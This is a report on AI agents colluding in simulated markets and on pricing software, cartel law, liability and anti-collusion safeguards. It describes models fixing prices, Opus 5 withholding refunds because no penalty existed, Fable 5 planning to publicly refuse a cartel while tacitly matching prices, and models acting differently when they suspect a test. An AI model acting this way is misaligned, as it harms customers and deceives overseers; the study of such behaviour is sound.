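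Fable 5.2 was suspicious when it ran a vending machine alone. Xinzhiyuan reports that the model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since some of the benchmark's suppliers are designed to cheat or fail.

Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain why Opus 5.5 never colluded in September, when Opus 5 had colluded in every game. cheema gives figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which investigators examine a model's internal states. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, a gap far too small to account for the change if the audits are any guide to the Arena. The figure for Mythos 5.2, released in November, was 43%. Anthropic did not report whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, which is cheema's main complaint.

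An agent's written reasoning also can't establish whether suspecting a simulation changed its behavior. Lee cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasons may differ from the computation that produced its action. Fable 5 might have withheld the payment even if it hadn't suspected a simulation, and an agent that never mentions a simulation may still suspect one.

The pricing experiments probably have a similar problem. In Lee's prompt, the agent is the pricing manager of "Firm A" and has a marginal cost of 1.00, which reads like a textbook exercise. A model trained on enough economics might recognise the exercise and give a memorised answer, either the competitive price or the monopoly price. The direction of this bias is unclear and may differ between models.

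### No law, few customers and no owner

In the July round, management never acted on the agents' complaints. TechRepublic compares this to a common failing in companies, where staff can report a problem but nothing happens. Opus 5 seems to have taken this into account when it reasoned, in one run, that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 across its six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

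An agent that withholds refunds because there is no penalty would presumably consider a penalty if there were one. The absence of law therefore increases collusion most among agents that weigh the risks, and hardly at all among those that refuse on principle. A working authority would also have learned of the July cartel quickly, because Sol complained to management that Opus 5 had broken their price agreement, which in a real market would have been close to a confession.

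Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. The pricing experiments represent customers with a formula, and even in Vending-Bench they mostly buy or ask for refunds, whereas real customers bargain. Anthropic's staff goaded the agent running their office shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In a 2026 talk, *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson described a similar case at a Stockholm café that the company had handed over to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer claimed to have been given a 99% discount, and the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. An agent this easy to talk down would struggle to keep prices high as part of a cartel. This may not protect customers for long, since GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini at the café, was much harder to manipulate.

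The simulated firms also have no owner who might read the agent's email and stop a price agreement. Adding one would probably reduce collusion, unless the owner liked the profits and preferred not to check.

### A street where nothing changes

In Lee's market, the same four firms sell to the same customers for 200 periods. No new firms can enter, every firm's cost is 1.00, and the demand formula never changes.

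Shutting newcomers out of the simulation matters a great deal, because a real cartel would give other firms a strong reason to enter the market. Suppose all four firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and a fifth opens with a similar product. By the demand formula, its most profitable price is about 1.57. At that price, it would take 56% of potential customers and earn 0.32 per period, about five times what it would earn if all five firms competed. Each original firm's profit would fall from 0.20 to 0.09.

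Identical, unchanging costs make a rival's price cuts easy to interpret. A real competitor that lowers its price may have found a cheaper supplier, and responding with a price war would be a costly mistake. Steady demand also makes secret discounts easier to detect. In the two-firm market, if both firms charge 1.81 and one secretly gives its customers 10% off, the other loses 30% of its sales. With fixed demand, that firm could be sure its rival had cheated, but a real shop might attribute the loss to bad weather.

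These omissions all make collusion easier in the simulation than in real markets, but others make it harder. The agents in most pricing experiments cannot write to each other, as real firms can. In the Arena, nearly every customer goes to the cheapest machine, which makes cheating unusually profitable, while real shops have loyal customers. The Arena's agents also know when the year will end, whereas real shops rarely know their last day of business. Chains also compete with each other in many towns at once, so one that undercuts a rival in one town risks a price war in all of them.

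Real firms may also end up with high prices by mistake more often than simulated ones. According to Petersson's talk, when Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the agent found no sales outside those hours in the records and concluded that the hours were right, although the café had never opened at any other time. An agent could make the same mistake about a low price it had never tried. Fish and colleagues reduced this risk in their pricing experiments by telling agents to explore, an instruction that an ordinary owner might not think to give.

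### Few runs and short-lived models

The Arena results come from a handful of games. If a model stays out of cartels in all four of its games, its true rate of collusion could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. If another model colludes in all six of its games, its true rate could be as low as 61%. Showing that a model's rate is below 5% would take about 60 games without a cartel.

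Cost is one obstacle. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees for each simulated year run by GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. If an agent costs as much in the Arena as it does alone, 60 games between three copies of Opus 5.5 would cost about $86,000.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Opus 5 is ahead of Opus 4.7 by $245, but the margin of error on Opus 5's average is $2,094. A small sample does not by itself bias results towards collusion or competition, but the press is more likely to report a cartel than a year of price cuts.

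Models change faster than researchers can study them. Andon Labs tested at least six Claude models between February and September 2026, and Fish and colleagues' main GPT-4 data were more than two and a half years old when they added GPT-5.2. A change in training can alter how a model behaves in business without the owner knowing. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic removed training that focused on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Opus 4.8 made less money and behaved better, but Opus 5 returned to much of the old behaviour. Andon Labs believes that the removed training had contributed to earlier models' dishonest dealing. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without that component.

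How often one model colludes is therefore a poor guide to how often its successor will. Findings about what changes models' behaviour may hold for longer. For example, experiments on models from more than one developer have already found that a single sentence in the prompt can change the prices the models set.

### Would people do the same?

Andon Labs' published comparisons are only between models, so they don't show whether people would collude as often in the same game. If three business students ran the vending machines under the same instruction and also fixed prices in every game, the cartels would be evidence about the game more than about AI. Human managers form real cartels too, so a regulator needs to know whether replacing them with agents would increase or reduce collusion.

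Economists have run experiments for decades on how people set prices without communicating. Lee cites one by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in which people chose how much to produce in Cournot markets with two, three, four or five firms. With two firms, people sometimes colluded by holding back output. With three, they produced roughly the competitive quantity. With four or five, they never colluded, and output was typically at or above the competitive level.

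Compared with those results, some language models look much more collusive than people. In Lee's markets, four Claude firms or four Gemini firms captured more than 70% of the monopoly gain. The comparison is loose because Lee's agents chose prices rather than quantities and had 200 periods to settle. The result also depends on the model, since four DeepSeek firms captured far less.

A fairer comparison puts people and algorithms in the same market. Werner (2021) did this with Q-learning algorithms, varying how many of the firms used one. In two-firm markets, prices rose or stayed the same as algorithms replaced people. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition only when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. So a market can become more collusive when algorithms replace human sellers, but a single firm adopting one may make little difference.

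Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner compared people with learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to exploit the other. The conditions that made people cooperate more mostly had the same effect on the algorithms. However, people and algorithms tended to use different strategies, and the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or was not in a player's interest. This gives some reason to think that older experiments with people hold lessons for algorithms, at least about which conditions favour collusion. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from text written by people and may or may not resemble people more closely than a Q-learner does.

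People in a laboratory also know they are in an experiment. Economists deal with this by paying them according to the profit they make, so their choices have real consequences. Economists have no obvious way to do the same for an AI agent.

### Building a better test

Real businesses avoid the problem of simulated customers, but they produce little data. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists 15 businesses run by competing AI models. In early December 2026 they had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 had lost money. Andon Labs' San Francisco store made 512 sales in its first 16 weeks or so, fewer than five a day. That is too few to show much about how its prices respond to a rival's. And if an agent at one store did agree to fix prices, researchers couldn't rerun the week to see whether it would do so again.

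Petersson proposes a compromise in which researchers copy a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done and written so far, and then continue in simulation. They can rerun the simulation as often as they like and with different models. Andon Labs tried this with a radio station whose AI host had agreed to play a Nazi marching song for a listener. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

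The same method could test for explicit collusion. A researcher could copy the San Francisco store, have a neighbouring shop email it a proposal for a minimum price, and count how often each model accepts. According to Petersson, agents in these copies show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. A few turns are enough to answer a cartel invitation, but perhaps not to follow a price agreement through months of cheating and retaliation. To study that, researchers would still need a full simulated market with more of the features that current ones lack.

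| Feature | A more informative version | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Several ordinary profit briefs, none with "whatever it takes" | How much collusion comes from the wording |
| Awareness | A real firm's history, with and without a line saying that it is a test | Whether suspicion raises or lowers collusion |
| Law | An authority that sometimes investigates complaints and imposes fines | Whether agents respond to the risk of a penalty |
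| Owner | Someone who reads a weekly summary and can change the instruction | Whether ordinary supervision is enough |
| Entry | A new shop that opens when profits stay high | Whether cartels survive the competition they attract |
| Demand and costs | Both vary, and each firm knows only its own costs | Whether agents mistake bad luck for cheating |
| Communication | The same market with and without email | How much collusion depends on messages |

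Adding all seven features at once would make the market more realistic but would not show which ones mattered. Researchers could start with the full version and remove one feature at a time, which takes eight versions of the market. Running 60 games of each version, with three GPT-6 Sol agents per game, would cost about $150,000 in fees at September's prices. Paid human players in the same eight markets would cost more, but they would provide the missing human baseline.

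## Pricing software in real markets and the law that applies to it

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords began using software to set prices before language models could run a business, and economists have measured what happened to their prices. These studies involve real customers, but none of the software is a language model running a firm. The studies can therefore show what automated pricing does to a market, but not what an AI agent would choose to do.

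### Petrol stations that bought pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public database, which gave the researchers three years of prices for every station. The database doesn't record which stations used software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did.

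*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes how the study inferred which stations had adopted pricing software. A station that adopts software should change its prices more often, respond faster to rivals, and react differently to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four behaviours, the researchers found the week in which the station changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

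Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a manager who buys software may also be better at the job. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters helps pay for software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the markup over the wholesale price) by about 15%.

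In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software, and were almost 40% higher there than where none had. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues put the price increase in two-station markets at 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this pattern, since they would also help stations with no competitors, and those stations gained little or nothing. The draft also found two signs of tacit collusion. First, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as if it needed time to learn. Second, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. If the software had only made stations react faster, it should have sped up both responses.

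One weakness of this evidence is that the average effect is sensitive to how adopters are identified. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average margin increase of only 9%, although the estimate for markets where every station adopted barely changed. A brand's headquarters may also have changed its pricing strategy when it bought the software, in which case the estimated effect of the software would include both changes. Matching a price cut can also be ordinary competition, as Tran and Yu's baseline shows.

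A shared supplier is another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two stations advised by the same supplier might charge similar prices without either threatening the other, as in Cao and Hu's theory. Clark and Ershov can't see which software each station uses, and they recommend that competition authorities take a census. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company in the study.

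Germany created the price database in 2013 partly out of concern about tacit collusion. Drivers can use it to find cheap fuel, but it also lets every station's software detect a rival's price cut almost at once, and fast detection makes collusion easier to sustain.

### Online sellers that undercut and reset

Software can also lower prices, at least at first. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies Amazon sellers that use repricing tools, which automatically adjust a seller's price when competitors change theirs. Sellers that started using a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

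Undercutting is bad for the sellers, so the companies that make these tools developed "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers of a phone case undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price reaches $8. Overnight, one seller's tool raises its price to $12. If the other seller's tool is set to stay a cent below, it goes up to $11.99, and the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

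If prices in a market fell by 10% and then rose by 11.4%, they would end up almost where they started, though the two estimates cover different sets of markets. Musolff's model predicts that customers would fare worse than this, with the average price over a cycle reaching the monopoly level. But price cycles were still rare in the data. People at software companies designed the resetting strategy, so its success does not show that an agent would discover it if given an ordinary instruction to make a profit.

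Sellers on these platforms also bid for advertising, which can reverse the usual result that learning algorithms raise prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combines simulations with Amazon data to show that the algorithms can settle on prices below that level when searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort. The algorithms coordinate on lower advertising bids, and the savings make lower prices profitable. This effect cannot appear in experiments where sellers set only prices.

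### When one firm reprices faster

Brown and MacKay (*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, 2019) found that prices can rise without collusion if one firm's software is faster than another's. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

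Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* illustrates how pricing software can raise prices with the example of a retailer whose software always charges $3 less than a slower rival. If the rival charges the competitive price of $15, the software immediately charges $12. Cutting its price won't help the rival, because the software will cut too. The rival does better to accept fewer customers at a higher price, perhaps $20, and the fast retailer then charges $17.

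The same thing happens in the two-firm market used in the pricing experiments, where the competitive price is 1.47. Suppose one firm sets its price for the week, and the other responds within the hour with its most profitable price. Under the demand formula, the slow firm does best to charge 1.64, and the fast firm then charges 1.54. The slow firm earns 6% more than it would if both set prices at the same time, and the fast firm earns 32% more. Neither firm is punishing the other. If the slow firm cut its price slightly, the fast firm would cut its own by about 44% as much, because that is its most profitable response.

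Using a model fitted to the allergy medicines, Brown and MacKay estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raises average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures compare actual prices with simulated ones, so they depend more on assumptions than a before-and-after comparison would. Retailers may also differ in ways unrelated to speed, such as customer loyalty.

Simple pricing rules can also produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay cite two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27%, and the price reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, that would take about 52 rounds.

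These mechanisms matter for AI-operated firms because an agent can reprice every hour while a person still runs a competing shop nearby. Local prices could rise even if the agent never considered collusion.

### Shops that AI agents already run

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent's pricing was generous and did not suggest a tendency to collude. It handed out discount codes, gave some items away, and offered a 25% employee discount even though nearly all its customers were employees. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus went from $2.50 to $2.95.

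The closest thing the agent had to a competitor was an employee fridge with free drinks. A customer pointed out that selling Coke Zero for $3.00 made little sense when the fridge next to it had it for free, but the agent carried on. Even with a real rival, the agent could not have written to it, because its email tool did not send real emails and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler.

Later agents are better at business, and Andon Labs' vending machines, San Francisco store and Stockholm café also sell to real people. But none of these businesses is known to compete with another AI-operated firm, so they cannot show whether such firms would collude with each other. At most, they could show whether an agent would fix prices with a human-run competitor.

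Larger companies have started to use language models too. Keppo and colleagues report that Delta uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. They wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. No field study of language-model pricing seems to have appeared since.

The German study is therefore still the closest real-world evidence, and its most useful finding is that margins rose only where every local station had adopted pricing software. If AI-operated firms behave similarly, the first ones in a local market might have little effect on prices, and a study of early adopters could miss an effect that appears once their competitors switch too. The comparison is limited, though, because a language model can respond to a rival without a year of local data and can also email that rival directly.

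### What cartel law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and UK law has a similar rule. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, for example by telling each other what they plan to charge.

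High prices alone do not violate any of these laws. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break the law in most countries, even if tacit collusion follows. They explain that authorities look for communication because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because authorities cannot observe the pricing rules people have in mind.

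The table applies these principles to conduct described earlier. Real cases would depend on their details.

| Conduct | Likely position under cartel law |
|---|---|
| Three agents agree by email to charge at least $2.15 | Illegal price fixing, even if one of them cheats immediately |
| An agent proposes a minimum price and every rival refuses | No agreement, though US regulators can treat the invitation itself as unfair competition |
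| An agent refuses a cartel in writing, then decides alone to match its rivals' high prices | Usually legal |
| Two agents hold a high price because each expects the other to match a cut | Usually legal if they have had no contact |
| Two agents add the same markup out of habit | Legal |
| Competitors use software that pools their private data | Possibly illegal |

An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if they use software to carry it out. In 2016 the UK competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, and Trod had used repricing software to keep to the deal.

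Under EU law, a firm that stays silent after learning of a proposal to limit price competition can be presumed to have colluded. In a case about Lithuanian travel agencies, the administrator of a shared booking system sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies that knew about the message had taken part in the collusion, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. If an AI agent received such a message and no person read it, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew about it.

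The law therefore gives an agent that weighs legal risk a reason to prefer tacit collusion. In one vending test, Claude Fable 5 planned to refuse a cartel in writing and then match its rivals' prices, which is close to what a cautious lawyer might allow. A ban on agreements can still help customers, but less so if agents are good at coordinating without messages.

An American court can fine a company up to $100 million for collusion, or more in some cases, and send a manager to prison for up to ten years. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The deterrent effect of these penalties depends on the chance of being caught, because a patient firm would be deterred only if the expected penalty were close to its whole gain from collusion.

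Some economists want the law to cover more than communication. Clark and Ershov describe a proposal by Harrington and others for authorities to prohibit particular pricing rules, since an algorithm's rule is written in its code. A language model has no line of code that specifies when to respond to a price cut, so an authority would have to infer its rule by testing it.

Prohibiting collusive rules would not help where prices rise because one firm can change its prices faster than its rivals. MacKay and Brown made this point in a letter to the UK competition authority, writing that the slower firms in their example "are not colluding". In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein treat this as a separate kind of harm that needs its own policy. The Brookings article suggests restricting the use of rivals' prices in algorithms, or limiting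 how often firms can change prices. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues give the first idea some support, since agents charged less when the rival's price was hidden. The second would also stop firms from responding quickly to changes in cost or demand, and they might charge more to cover that risk.

### The RealPage case

The main American test of these principles involves RealPage, the largest US provider of software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's two main products collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures from competing landlords and used them to recommend rents to each one. Rules called guardrails could override the model's usual output, and these overrides tended to push rents up.

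The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. It alleged that landlords had illegally agreed to share sensitive information and to align their prices by using software designed for that purpose. It did not need to show that landlords had discussed rents with each other, although it also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing at meetings hosted by RealPage. It quoted people saying that a rising tide raises all ships as evidence that they understood the effect.

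RealPage settled in November 2025. Rico (2025) reports that it did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which a judge approved in 2026 according to WSOC-TV, the company has to change how its software works:

- With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
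- A landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the limits for doing so individually.
- RealPage can't discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation.
- If the software limits how far a rent can move from one day to the next, the limit must be the same in both directions.

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

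The landlord LivCor also settled, agreeing to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Renters' lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The federal settlement may not end the litigation against RealPage, since a group of states reportedly wants to continue its own case (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

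The defendants settled these cases, so it remains unclear how far the government's theory reaches. In a September 2026 filing about the landlord Pinnacle, the Justice Department argues that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their prices by adopting and using its software, and that they understood the software's likely effect. Two shops that subscribe to the same language model also have contracts with a common supplier, but a general-purpose model is not designed to align prices and normally doesn't give one customer's private data to another. In a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that the hotels did not restrain competition merely by separately licensing the same pricing software.

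The RealPage judgment would allow most of the set-ups in the pricing experiments, even if it applied to every firm. Software may still use advertised rents, which the judgment treats as public data, and Fish and colleagues' agents see only the prices their rivals post. The judgment would affect Tian's experiment, where a model read both firms' recent profits and gave both the same advice, and it would slow the feedback in Cao and Hu's theory by requiring year-old data. It also lets software set prices without a person approving each one, as long as each landlord chooses the limits.

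### New state laws

California and New York have changed their laws to cover shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. It is illegal to use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade or to pressure someone to adopt its recommendations.

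The definition doesn't require the data to be private, so a popular language model that reads rivals' advertised prices might qualify. A plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or pressure. But AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour. If two agents kept prices high without communicating, their owners could face an expensive lawsuit even if they eventually won. That risk may discourage some tacit collusion and some harmless pricing.

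New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. The law treats landlords who knowingly or with reckless disregard set rents on the software's recommendations as having agreed not to compete. This removes the need to prove that the landlords communicated, but only when they use such software. The law would probably not cover two landlords whose separate AI agents learned to match each other's rents.

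The European and British positions rely more on existing law. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant under the firm's control, and concludes that the firm is liable for illegal prices even if an algorithm set them. In Britain, an expert panel advised the government in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms tacitly coordinating by themselves. Experiments since then have produced some of that evidence, though mostly in simulated markets.

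### Who would be liable

Suppose an owner tells an agent to make a profit, and the agent fixes prices with a competitor by email without any person knowing. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* quotes Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who has studied misconduct in vending simulations with Andon Labs. Soltes asks whether responsibility lies with the company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, or the manager who chose to use it.

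The case for holding the company liable is that it collects the profit, writes the instruction and can read the agent's messages. If ignorance were a defence, the company might avoid reading them. Under European law, a firm can already be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk. Andon Labs has published tests in which some models fix prices repeatedly, so an owner who used one of those models unsupervised might find it hard to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable.

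The main objection to holding owners liable for an agent's collusion is that it is unfair to an owner who forbade collusion and checked the agent's work. But companies are usually liable when employees break such rules, and customers pay the same price whether or not the owner forbade collusion. A court might reduce, but not eliminate, the penalty for an owner who took precautions.

Soltes suggests that holding individual managers responsible may be the most straightforward answer, because it gives someone a personal reason to supervise the agent. But much of the benefit of an autonomous agent disappears if a person must check every decision. An agent that reprices one product every hour makes 8,760 pricing decisions a year, and checking each for a minute would take 146 hours. Reading only its messages to competitors would take far less time and catch explicit collusion, but would miss tacit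 collusion.

Criminal charges against a manager would be harder to justify. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and Soltes notes that the agents' reasoning logs can resemble evidence of one. But even if a log shows that the agent understood it was fixing prices, it doesn't show that the manager knew.

The developer can test the model against copies of itself and against other models before release, and one change to its training could affect thousands of firms. A small shop can't run those tests or change the training. Clark and Ershov describe a 2018 report in which Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory board, suggested that if evidence of harm grew, liability could be extended to third parties that contribute technical expertise to collusive algorithms. The commission also raised the possibility of making firms that break competition law prove that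 their algorithms did not contribute.

A developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose model and doesn't write the shop's instructions. The experiments with different wordings suggest that whether a model appears to collude can depend on the customer's prompt. RealPage, by contrast, built its software to set rents. The argument against the developer would be stronger if its own tests had shown that the model fixes prices under ordinary instructions and it had then released the model without warning customers.

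Courts would also have to decide how to divide a penalty among the colluding firms. Blaming the firm that raised the price could punish one that gained relatively little, like the price leader in Lee's mixed markets. A penalty based on each firm's extra profit would fall more heavily on the followers, but they may have done nothing illegal if the arrangement was tacit.

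## Safeguards tried in simulation

An owner who fears a cartel case can tell the agent not to collude. If that fails, a regulator could fine the firms, bring in another seller or require changes to the model itself. Researchers have tried versions of all four safeguards in simulated markets.

### Telling an agent not to collude

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested such instructions in the standard two-firm market. Their main model was a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They left out the notes that Fish and colleagues' agents kept, and began each run with a round of prices close to the competitive level. Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a milder text, which warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.

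The table shows average prices in both studies. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

| Model | Text added to the prompt | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | The same, with a description of how cartels work | 1.67 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | The government is monitoring your behaviour | 1.67 | 1.62 |
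| GPT-5.4 | Avoid intentional and tacit collusion | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit wording | A regulator is monitoring the market | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting wording | A regulator is monitoring the market | 1.40 | 1.45 |

Asking the small model not to collude made customers worse off but also cut the firms' profits, so the agents were probably making pricing mistakes rather than colluding more skilfully. The model set prices poorly even with no rival, earning only 72% of the highest possible profit. It earned 88% when the researchers told it to maximise demand instead. Fish and colleagues would have excluded such a model from their two-firm experiment.

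Given the same request, GPT-5.4 charged almost exactly the competitive price. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts work better on other models, but conclude that reasoning models tend to collude regardless of the firm's prompt. Their evidence supports that conclusion only for the small model. In an earlier experiment by Keppo and colleagues, a plain request even pushed GPT-5-mini's prices well below the competitive level. An instruction not to collude is therefore worth including, but an owner can't know how it will affect prices without testing it on the model in use.

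Garra's warning helped less than one might expect from GPT-5.4's results. Under the profit wording, prices still ended above the competitive level in six of seven runs. Under the undercutting wording, where prices were already below the competitive level, the warning raised them slightly.

Instructions from other people, such as a manager's demand for better results, might also undo some of the benefit of a warning in the prompt. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers that could message one another. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), regulatory oversight reduced collusion in that experiment, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

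### Monitoring and fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with outside enforcement. It used Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms sell the same two products and each firm can make one of them more cheaply. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. Each of these six pairings was run 15 times under every condition, for 90 runs per condition.

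The prohibition barred agents from coordinating quantities, restricting output, or specialising in one product while leaving the other to the rival. It also said that someone might be monitoring their decisions, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

Under enforcement, a simple program checked the firms' output in every round. It looked for firms that changed their output in the same direction at the same time, firms that kept producing nearly equal amounts, a product that one firm dominated, and a firm that concentrated on one product. When it found enough evidence, it issued a warning. If the pattern continued, it took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and could finally bar the firm from the market for several rounds. A firm could regain good standing by diversifying. Every prompt stated both firms' standing and explained how to recover.

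The researchers scored market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

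Enforcement lowered the average score in all six line-ups. The prohibition had inconsistent effects, lowering the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when two copies of Grok-4 Fast competed but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to stop colluding unless

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

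The prohibition carried no penalty for colluding. In this market, dividing the products perfectly raises each firm's profit by 356 per round, to 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit is 630, which outweighs the gain if the program catches the firm in at least 57% of rounds. If the fine is the whole profit, catching the firm in one round out of five is enough. The program acted often enough to make this a real threat, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times over the 90 runs.

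The prohibition may also have failed because it was hard to follow. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own firm's profit, and a firm that mostly makes its low-cost products is already doing that. Every round, the enforcement notices gave firms a more specific instruction to diversify. Some of the improvement could therefore come from repeating clear advice, and a trial with the notices but no fines would show how much.

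It is less clear whether enforcement helped customers. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms mirror each other in this way, the score is 4, which counts as severe collusion. But 85 units of each product then reach the market, compared with 73 under competition, so customers pay $57.50 instead of $63.33.

The score can also miss real harm. If each firm made 27.5 units of each product, the price would rise to $72.50 and each firm would earn more than under competition, but the score would be 0. The program might still flag this, because it looks for firms that produce nearly equal amounts. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but fines account for some of that, so the fall doesn't show that prices fell. The trial is strong evidence that sanctions can change what agents do, but weaker evidence that these sanctions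 made the market more competitive.

Small fines achieved little in a pricing market. Riemer and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter model act as the authority and told it to keep its fines as low as possible. It fined the firms about 4% of their profits. In the two-firm market, the firms earned 23% more without fines than under competition, so the fines left them most of the gain from high prices. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. With three firms, prices were higher with fines than without.

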